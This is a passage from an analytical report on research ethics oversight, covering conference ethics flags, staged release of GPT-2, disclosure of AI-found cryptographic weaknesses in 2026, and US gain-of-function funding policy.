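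NeurIPS (2026) sets out a similar process in its handbook but treats some dual-use concerns separately. If a paper plainly fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, the reviewer should tell the area chair and need not ask for an ethics review. The authors may then have to add the discussion before publication, or the paper may be rejected and the authors encouraged to try another conference. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can, whatever its scientific merit. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare. In past cases the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

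ICLR asks for less, recommending but not requiring an ethics statement in its rules for papers due in September 2026. It also encourages reviewers to raise possible violations of its code of ethics, which allows ICLR to refuse to present work that breaks it. Researchers may submit rejected papers elsewhere, "modified or not". However, ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected ones, along with its reviews, so outsiders can check what the researchers did next.

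### What authors did after a rejection

Nishi and colleagues used those records to follow flagged papers after conference review. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 papers with at least one ethics flag, about 5% of submissions. The number of flagged papers per year rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026.

Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a public research index for later versions, using titles, authors' surnames and terms from the abstracts. They read 601 likely matches and kept 446 that were clearly the same project.

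For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the result in one of five categories.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
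| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |

Nishi and colleagues count only the last three categories, which contain 76 papers (17%), as changes to the research. Some of these authors removed identifying details, introduced consent or IRB review, or added safety tests. Others changed how they released their data. By this standard, adding a paragraph about employers would change only the wording of the face team's paper. Keeping the weights private would change the team's procedure, and retraining the model on volunteers' photographs would change its method.

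The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length in the rebuttal, their written reply before the decision, and conceded part of it, but some of those concessions were missing from the later version of the paper. A reviewer who likes the rebuttal can raise the paper's score. After a rejection, that reviewer has no further influence, and the next conference's reviewers may not notice the same problem.

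This explanation is plausible, but Nishi and colleagues do not report how many concessions disappeared, and they chose the 25 cases for variety. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the reviewers who had not raised the concern. Authors in that position could reasonably conclude that their paper was not rejected over ethics.

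Three authors agreed to interviews. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another, whose paper had been rejected, called several criticisms fair and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. That author still considered the central objection a matter of presentation.

### How to read the 17%

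Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors change what they publish more readily than what they study or build. Their figures support this for the papers they traced. It is harder to tell how much of the 83% represents a failure of ethics review.

Some authors who changed only their wording may have done what the reviewers wanted. ICML expects that authors can often resolve a concern by discussing more fully the risks or the steps they took to follow the law. Other flags are mistakes, and a team that changes nothing in response to one has behaved sensibly. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for a reviewing system that several language-technology conferences share, describe recurring patterns of false flags.

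Comparing texts can also make better reporting look like better conduct, because a new sentence about consent may describe something the team did before it first submitted the paper. Six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely involved practices that were already in place. The four researchers who did the coding met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed when working separately.

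The 446 papers also leave out the projects that flags may have affected most. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have given up because of a flag, and they could not confidently match the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers to a later version. If all of those teams abandoned their projects because of a flag, flags changed or ended 80% of the 1,857 projects. If none of them abandoned or changed their projects because of a flag, the figure is at most 4%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide because the outcomes of most of the projects are unknown.

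The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, so the 17% comes only from authors over whom the conference no longer had any power. A conference has the most power over authors whose papers it is about to accept, because it can make them remove a dataset before acceptance, as NeurIPS did in 2020.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. Authors change their methods between submissions for many reasons, and some of the 76 would have made the same changes without a flag. The invented comparisons below show how much the meaning of 17% depends on what a comparison group would have shown.

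| If it turned out that... | ...then the 17% would mean that |
|---|---|
| 5% of similar papers without a flag changed in the same ways | flags prompted about 54 of the 76 changes, or one for every eight flagged papers |
| 17% of similar papers without a flag did so | flags had no effect on methods or procedures |
| only half the flags called for a change to the research | authors made about a third of the changes they should have made |
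| authors acted on 20% of technical criticisms after a rejection | authors took ethical criticism about as seriously as any other |
| authors acted on 60% of technical criticisms after a rejection | authors gave ethical criticism much less weight |

ICLR's records would allow some of these comparisons. Researchers could match flagged papers with unflagged ones on similar subjects and with similar scores, then code both sets without knowing which papers had been flagged. A conference could make a stronger comparison because it knows who its reviewers are. Some reviewers probably flag far more readily than others, so whether a borderline paper gets a flag depends partly on which reviewers it happens to get. Comparing papers that had strict reviewers with papers that had lenient ones would come close to an experiment. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing every year, so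 it could also randomly assign some minor concerns to ethics review and leave the others to the area chair.

Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier review but did not test it. The nearest comparison is Stanford's funding review, where 4 of the 16 researchers interviewed (25%) named a concrete change. With so few interviews, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. The Stanford figure also comes from researchers' own accounts, while the ICLR figure comes from comparing papers. For both reasons, the two figures do not show that early review works better.

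The ICLR result weakens one assumption that favours late review. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, late review averted 100 units of harm because every correct flag had its full effect. If authors acted on only 17% of those flags, late review would avert 17 units, and early advice would do better if researchers followed more than about 9% of it. Conferences can hold accepted authors to conditions, so 17 units is too low for them, but the original 100 was too high.

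### Making a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues most want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags, in confidence, when they resubmit a paper. Authors would give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern, without passing on the earlier review or its scores to the ordinary reviewers. The new conference could disagree with the earlier one.

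In computer security, a neighbouring field, conferences can reach different ethics decisions on the same paper. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 researchers about ethics review at the field's four leading conferences. One researcher had seen one of these conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

One objection is that a paper's history prejudices reviewers. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), a study of novice reviewers' bias against resubmissions, notes that NeurIPS 2020 required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to declare their changes. NeurIPS now tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews, because doing so could reveal who wrote the paper. Keeping the flag from the ordinary reviewers would prevent much of this bias. But the ethics reviewer would still know that someone had seen a problem, and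 might be more likely to find one. A mistaken flag could then follow a project from conference to conference unless it lapsed once an ethics reviewer had found no problem.

Disclosure would also depend largely on authors' honesty. Anyone can look up an ICLR flag, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only when the authors agree. Authors could also choose a conference that does not ask about earlier flags, or rely on a preprint they already posted. Some reviewers might hesitate to raise a flag if they knew it would stay with a student's paper for years.

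Ethics review also takes a lot of work. In 2026 NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers. At five papers each, giving two ethics reviews to each of ICLR's 1,100 flagged papers would take 440 people. Area chairs could dismiss many of the flags first, as they do at ICML, but old flags would add to the queue. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* for language technology conferences call for scheduling at least two to three weeks for ethics review.

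### Asking before the work is done

Another proposal would involve conferences much earlier by requiring authors to submit their plans for ethics review before they could submit the full paper. Reviewers could then question how a team intended to collect its data or run its experiments, and conferences would keep the later review for broader criticism.

This could have led the face team to discuss consent before it copied any portraits. It would also give conferences some control over researchers whose universities have no suitable committee. The Linux and Reddit experiments might have gone differently if, before starting, the researchers had needed a conference's permission to publish.

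Reviewing research plans early would create a lot of extra work. ICLR reviewers flagged only about 5% of papers, so if early reviewers were no more suspicious, about 95 of every 100 plans would come from teams whose finished papers would never have been flagged. Many teams also do not know a year ahead where they will submit, and their plans change. Some would collect the data first and file the plan afterwards, which a conference could not easily detect.

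Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a voluntary service at security conferences that answered authors' questions about ethics but closed after attracting little interest. One reason was that the authors who most needed advice might not have thought much about ethics beforehand. Three junior researchers still wanted to consult ethics committees about their ideas, but at least four senior researchers thought the committees lacked the time.

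The failure of that service supports a narrow requirement more than a universal one. Conferences could ask for a plan only when a study involves deception, experiments on live systems or large collections of personal data. Authors would then only have to recognise their type of study, as with guidance that lists categories of research. Conferences could also agree to accept one another's reviews. Hantke and colleagues suggest that the security conferences share a steering body, which could also advise on difficult research at the design stage.

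### Better reviewers and stronger disclosure

Nishi and colleagues also want ethics reviewers who know the authors' field. Authors are more likely to accept criticism from people who understand their work. One interviewee discounted a reviewer who kept objecting to text the authors had already removed. Another felt that computer scientists had focused on one aspect of the paper and missed the larger picture.

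But people from the same field may also share its blind spots. Stanford's panel guarded against this by adding a reader from a different field. USENIX Security, one of the four security conferences, similarly paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025. Two of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned this arrangement, and both said it worked well. It requires two people for each paper and enough philosophers willing to review security papers.

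Other proposals would require more of authors whose work is dual-use. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that conferences and online repositories require disclosure and enforce conditions on how people use the research. This is part of their wider argument that institutions should be able to veto the military transfer and deployment of AI research, though not inquiry or publication. They argue that without this veto, writing down the risks can become a substitute for acting on them.

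In the survey of papers on AI hacking agents, most authors who recognised dual use reported no concrete countermeasure, which partly supports that worry. But a conference can do little about a defence contractor that uses a published method five years later. Sahoo and colleagues illustrate their case with a simple model in which responsibility becomes fully enforceable as soon as a veto exists, so the model cannot show whether enforcement would work.

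Conferences have more control over what authors release with their papers. NeurIPS already expects safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. It could also ask authors to name the safeguard and the person responsible for it, and to describe the remaining risk. Area chairs could then check that the safeguard is in place before publication. This would be more useful than another paragraph about possible misuse.

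### Effects on the next project

Conferences have a clear advantage in reach over every earlier stage. In 2026 alone, ICLR reviewers flagged nearly seven times as many papers as the number of proposals Stanford's panel had reviewed by late 2024. Conferences also set expectations in public, so a student who has never met an ethics committee can read in ICLR's reviews what other researchers objected to.

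A review that comes too late to change one project can still influence the team's next one. If a reviewer objects to the face team's portraits, it is too late to ask those people for consent, but the team might ask the people whose portraits it uses next. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that impact statements would eventually lead researchers to steer their work towards benefiting society. Nishi and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because they followed the same project from one version to the next.

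The best evidence comes from security researchers, and it is limited. USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every paper in 2025. One researcher told Hantke and colleagues that the conference had prompted more thinking about ethics than any other, and that later papers now start from that thinking. More than half of the 20 researchers said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. A senior researcher said that questionable studies possible 15 years ago could not be done today.

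Others complied with as little effort as possible. Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A third researcher said they would not have read educational material before writing it. In the first round under the new rule, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. Researchers will remember to include the section after that, but they may not think about it. One interviewee compared strict enforcement to complex password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

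Counting words gives a similar result. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four security conferences and found terms related to ethics in almost none until well into the late 2000s, but in 22% of those from 2024. The increase came before any of the four required an ethics section. But the growth of research on human users, where ethics sections were already common, may explain part of it, and the word count cannot show whether anyone ran a safer experiment.

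The rise in ICLR's ethics flags is also hard to interpret, because research may have become more worrying, reviewers may have become more alert, or there may simply have been more papers.

A researcher could test directly whether ethics review affects later projects by following authors instead of papers. ICLR reveals who wrote rejected papers after its decisions, so the researcher could take people whose papers drew a privacy flag, find similar authors whose papers did not, and compare how each group handled personal data in its next study. The comparison should cover only projects that began after the reviews came out. It would take a few years, but the oldest public flags date from 2022, and many authors flagged that year have probably finished another project by now.

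## When does withholding or delaying publication reduce harm?

Conferences can review only what researchers submit, but people with a dangerous result can keep it to themselves, or publish the paper and withhold the model. The knowledge already exists by then, so the benefit of withholding depends on how soon someone else will have what was withheld and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### The forms of publication control

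Whittlestone and Ovadya divide publication into choices about what researchers release, when they release it and who receives it. Each form of publication control restricts at least one of these choices.

| Form | What the researchers do | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | Release neither the finding nor the artefact | Both, until someone leaks or rediscovers them |
| Delay | Release everything, but later | Both, for a limited time |
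| Removal of details | Publish the finding without the steps needed to repeat it | Part of the idea, since readers still learn that it works |
| Staged release | Publish an artefact in steps and watch for misuse between them | The artefact |
| Structured access | Let vetted or monitored users work with an artefact without a copy | The artefact |
| Private notice | Tell the people who can fix a problem before telling anyone else | The idea, as long as they keep the secret |

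In 2011, a US advisory board asked for details to be removed from two bird flu papers. Delays are harder for outsiders to interpret, because companies also hold papers back for commercial reasons.

Controls on an artefact fail if someone copies it. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Under structured access, the developer doesn't plan to release copies at all, but somebody has to decide who can use the system. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted-user programmes for their biology products, GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science.

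A company that builds a model has an interest in choosing friendly testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fearing that the company would deny them access to its next model.

Researchers can restrict data in a similar way. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science* in October, concerns AI-designed proteins and the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. The paper is public, but its authors placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are and what they plan to do. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous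 it is, and approved users sign an agreement before receiving anything. IBBIS can open up material later if the danger passes. Unlike users of a hosted model, these users get copies, so the arrangement depends on their keeping to the agreement.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biology, computer security and nuclear technology handle decisions about what to publish. They point out that a laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. This is a good reason to withhold when in doubt, though withholding can also do irreversible harm. For example, if nobody works on a defence for a year because nobody knew of the threat, publishing afterwards does not recover the lost time. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that laboratories store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A time stamp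 would let researchers prove later that they were first, which removes one reason to rush into print.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about the model and released a version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model and the training data, saying that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language in bulk.

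At first OpenAI gave no schedule for the rest. In May it announced that it would release larger versions in stages and study risks and benefits between releases, as it explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others were doing |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model, and kept back the largest versions |
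| August | 774 million | Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters; students at Brown University released their own full-size copy |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Others had already released larger models |

Other groups soon replicated GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. The Brown University copy was the most awkward for OpenAI because it came from two master's students who had never worked on language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They adapted Grover's code and had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, but their model still scored similarly to GPT-2 on most tests.

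Publishing the paper had made it much easier to replicate the model OpenAI was protecting. Anyone could read about the design, so the strength of the protection depended roughly on how expensive it was to build another.

Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, he decided not to release his copy after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Such conversations would presumably not have dissuaded a propagandist.

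OpenAI used the nine months to watch how people used the smaller versions and to let outside partners study the larger ones. In November OpenAI reported what they had found:

- Readers surveyed by Cornell researchers gave text from the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The next version scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last step was so small that it made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.
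- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

If one article in a hundred were machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both human-written and machine-written articles would wrongly flag about five human-written articles for every machine-written one it caught. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work.

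The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model may never have been good enough to be worth misusing. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Nobody ran a comparison that could distinguish these explanations, and doing so became impossible once copies of the model were available.

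Many machine-learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt and complained that they could not check the results without the model. Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model hindered work on countermeasures more than replication, because the models themselves were the best tools for detecting machine-generated text. Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent.

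People in AI policy viewed the experiment more favorably, mostly for Huyen's second reason. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them. By that measure the experiment had some success. Grover's developers and the start-up AI21 Labs both held back their largest models, and OpenAI kept to its own schedule in November partly to give others a complete test case. The experiment did much less to protect against fake text, since replication took about six months and defenders still had no reliable detector after nine months.

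### How long a secret has to last

Delay pays when defenders can use the time and when independent rediscovery, in which another group reaches the same result without access to the withheld work, is slow. If the chance of rediscovery is the same each month, then

Chance of no rediscovery = (1 − monthly chance)^(number of months)

If a fix takes eight months and the chance of rediscovery is 5% each month, the secret has a 66% chance of lasting until the fix is ready. If the monthly chance of rediscovery is 15%, that falls to 27%.

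| Time needed for the fix | 5% a month | 15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 85% |
| 8 months | 66% | 27% |
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% |

Secrecy that ends early still has some value. Over the eight months, defenders would get on average 6.4 full months of protection at the lower rate and 4.1 at the higher one. That time is useful if they can protect the most important systems first, but nearly worthless if the fix does nothing until it is complete.

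The monthly rate of discovery depends on how many groups are looking. Five groups with a 3% chance each produce a combined rate of about 14%. The rate can also rise as tools improve. If it starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points a month, the chance of going eight months without a discovery is 36%, compared with 66% if it stays at 5%.

Some rediscoveries do no harm because the people who make them also keep the result secret. If half of all rediscoverers would keep quiet, a 15% rediscovery rate has the effect of a 7.5% rate, and the secret has a 54% chance of going eight months without reaching anyone who would reveal or misuse it. Agreements among laboratories are therefore worth having even when they cannot bind everyone.

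Delaying publication does not help if no fix is coming. An eight-month delay to the face paper would not by itself protect job applicants, because they cannot change their faces. The delay would be worthwhile only if somebody used it to change what employers are allowed to do.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

AI companies have recently had to decide whether to publish research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and had found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. These first results were easy to publish because neither affected a system in use, and Anthropic described both openly.

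HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard, so an attack on it warned people before they had built anything on it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is now replacing its older public-key cryptography with "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and attacks made now can show which replacements deserve trust.

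The later findings concerned cryptography that people already rely on. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI gave part of the reason in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

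The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

Outsiders cannot check the unpublished discovery themselves. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it new and valid after a briefing from the NSA, and saw no immediate threat.

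This was private notice, followed by a public warning that left out the method. The combination suits the problem unusually well because most defenders do not need the method. A bank needs to know that it should replace its cryptography, but not how the attack works. With GPT-2, by contrast, the people building detectors wanted the model that OpenAI was withholding.

A warning also has a drawback, because it alerts rivals that there is something to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet replacement would take two years, with a 5% chance of rediscovery each month. The secret would have a 29% chance of lasting until the replacement was finished. If a public warning doubled the monthly chance to 10% but cut the work to eight months, the secret's chance of lasting would rise to 43%. The warning would make the secret less likely to last only if it pushed the monthly chance of rediscovery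 above about 14%.

The rate of rediscovery is unknown, but there are reasons to fear it is high. Two companies found weaknesses separately within what they call "recent months". *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports a similar case in July, when a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Both pairs of discoveries came from people using some of the strongest models available, so a group with weaker tools might take much longer. The dates the companies withheld would help outsiders estimate the rate, but they might also help a rival judge how capable a model it needs.

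The time needed for a fix is also uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. They had expected to take several years, and many organisations with smaller staffs probably still will. Switching also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

The companies were deliberately testing for this ability, and said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Although nobody could have predicted which weakness a model would find, they could decide before a test who would see the results, whom they would tell first, and what kind of finding would stay secret. An obvious dividing line is whether a result affects a system in use, which separates the July results from the December ones. The joint statement describes consultation after the discoveries and does not mention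 a plan made beforehand. Any laboratory about to run similar tests can write such a plan, much like the "if-then" commitments Hanke and colleagues suggest for biological models. OpenAI, by contrast, had to work out its policy for GPT-2 in public after the model was finished.

### Who gains more from publication

Debates about disclosure often draw on computer security, where researchers usually warn a software maker privately and publish once it has had time to fix the flaw. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Its critics also drew on computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, the other Brown student, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

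Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue against assuming that AI research can be handled like software flaws. In software, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Publishing the flaw after a short delay therefore does little harm and puts pressure on slow companies.

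Other fields lack such a remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, which can't be done over the internet. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium is worse still, because a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare cases by asking what attackers and defenders would have known without publication, and whether each side can use what it reads. For defenders, they also ask whether a good solution exists and can spread easily. The attackers whom publication helps most are those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

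Whom withholding hinders depends on what researchers withhold. An idea mainly helps strong teams that had nearly found it. Code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights therefore still had some value after two students copied the model, at least until they released their copy. Before then, a spammer who lacked $50,000 or the skill to train a copy still needed someone else's weights.

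Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which most would not want to give up. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can use a public detector to test their fakes and discard the ones it catches.

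This argument is about averages and covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. On the opposite side, people can argue for openness whether or not they think the models are dangerous. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and gave that as a reason for openness.

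Shevlane and Dafoe's most debatable step concerns research that someone else is about to publish. Researchers often say that their own restraint would make no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to take, because otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Leahy's change of mind suggests that such a norm can have some influence. But a team gains nothing by ignoring a rival's release of the same weights, and OpenAI said openly in November that larger models were out.

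The December weaknesses look easier to defend against than the risks in most of the AI cases that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, because a replacement exists, even if installing it everywhere is slow. Publishing the attack now would help people who could not have found it themselves, but would give defenders little beyond the instruction to switch.

### Withholding results or slowing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure of results that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time for repairs, but she opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing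 legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Shevlane and Dafoe would agree that keeping a result secret is less valuable when an adversary could find it independently, but they add that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. A foreign intelligence service might find the December weaknesses unaided, while a criminal gang probably would not. This difference supports withholding the method, but it gives much less support to halting the research, because the companies' continued work does not help a gang that cannot read the method.

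The risk of theft is a better reason for a halt. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because some officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed such accounts.

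Goldwasser's point about independent discovery does not address the fear of theft, since a thief does not need to discover anything. But a pause keeps knowledge from defenders as well as thieves, and defenders might not learn that a system is weak until someone attacks it. Better security at the laboratories, if it worked, would reduce the risk of theft without keeping defenders uninformed.

The restrictions have already spread from results to research tools. On 8 December Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, described new rules under which Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admitted that they might block some legitimate work, including number theory and the design of new cryptography. The percentage is not very reassuring,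 because hardly any sessions involve cryptography, and it does not show what share of cryptographers' sessions the safeguards would block.

Grubbs, a cryptographer, calls the safety concerns legitimate but fears that broad restrictions would cripple public cryptography research. He also expects the restrictions to hinder repairs, since engineers could use the same models to find vulnerable systems and test replacements. Large companies might negotiate exceptions that universities and start-ups could not. Structured access for vetted cryptographers would partly address this objection, but Anthropic's new rules apply even to customers in its Cyber Verification Program.

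## What have the life sciences learned from trying each stage?

American officials and biologists have argued for more than twenty years about when to intervene in dangerous research. They have tried intervening at publication, inside universities and at the funding stage. The best-known attempt to intervene at publication involved two papers about bird flu.

### Two finished papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spreads from person to person. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* traces the dispute to 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a version that could pass between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic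 and which changes health officials should watch for.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but had no power to compel anyone, asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

Flu-monitoring laboratories and vaccine developers had good reason to want the missing details, but no system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the full papers safely. The tiered access that researchers now use for sensitive protein-design data came more than a decade later. In February 2012 experts at a WHO meeting preferred full publication after a delay. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised manuscript abroad.

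At the end of March the board read revised versions of both papers and reversed itself. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Members had heard more about the benefits for monitoring, and most judged that the new versions would not directly help anyone misuse the work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

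Most of the useful options were gone before the board saw either paper. NIH could no longer fund a safer way of studying the question. The viruses were in freezers in two cities, where an accident could release them regardless of what the journals published. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so other flu researchers already knew it was possible. The board could still try to influence how much detail was published, when, and who received it, but after months of argument the journals published the details.

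In January 2012 the researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work to give everyone time to discuss it. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It probably did more to prevent an accident than editing the papers could have, because editing a paper doesn't change what happens in the laboratory.

### From publication back to funding

In 2004, the Fink Report had named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and recommended that experts review them before they began. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the American policies that grew out of the report. The first came out on 29 March 2012, as the board was beginning its second review of the bird flu papers.

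Much of the later argument was about gain-of-function research. Molecular biologists use the term for many routine techniques, but in policy debates it usually means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

| Date | What the US government did | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told funding agencies to look for risky projects among those they supported or were considering | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins |
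| September 2014 | Told universities and other institutions to find and review such projects themselves | The same list |
| October 2014 | Paused funding for some gain-of-function research | Influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | Let funding resume if a health department panel had weighed the risks and benefits | Enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Combined the earlier policies into one, to start a year later | A longer list of agents and experiments |
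| July 2026 | Banned funding for the riskiest work and ordered a single review body for doubtful cases | Any biological agent |

According to the notice in the Federal Register (2014), universities got a role in 2014 because they are the most familiar with what happens in their own laboratories. They had a year to set up their committees.

The 2017 panel later approved new bird flu work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. Officials compared the risks with the benefits while they could still refuse, though some people will find the approvals alarming. Reason magazine (2025) reports a long-standing complaint that none of these policies restrained the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

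The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before. Universities had already written procedures for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). COGR, an association of research universities, complained in a joint letter with two other groups that NIH had still not supplied details such as what the required documents should contain.

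### What the 2026 policy requires

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. Most of the work it requires comes before a grant is awarded.

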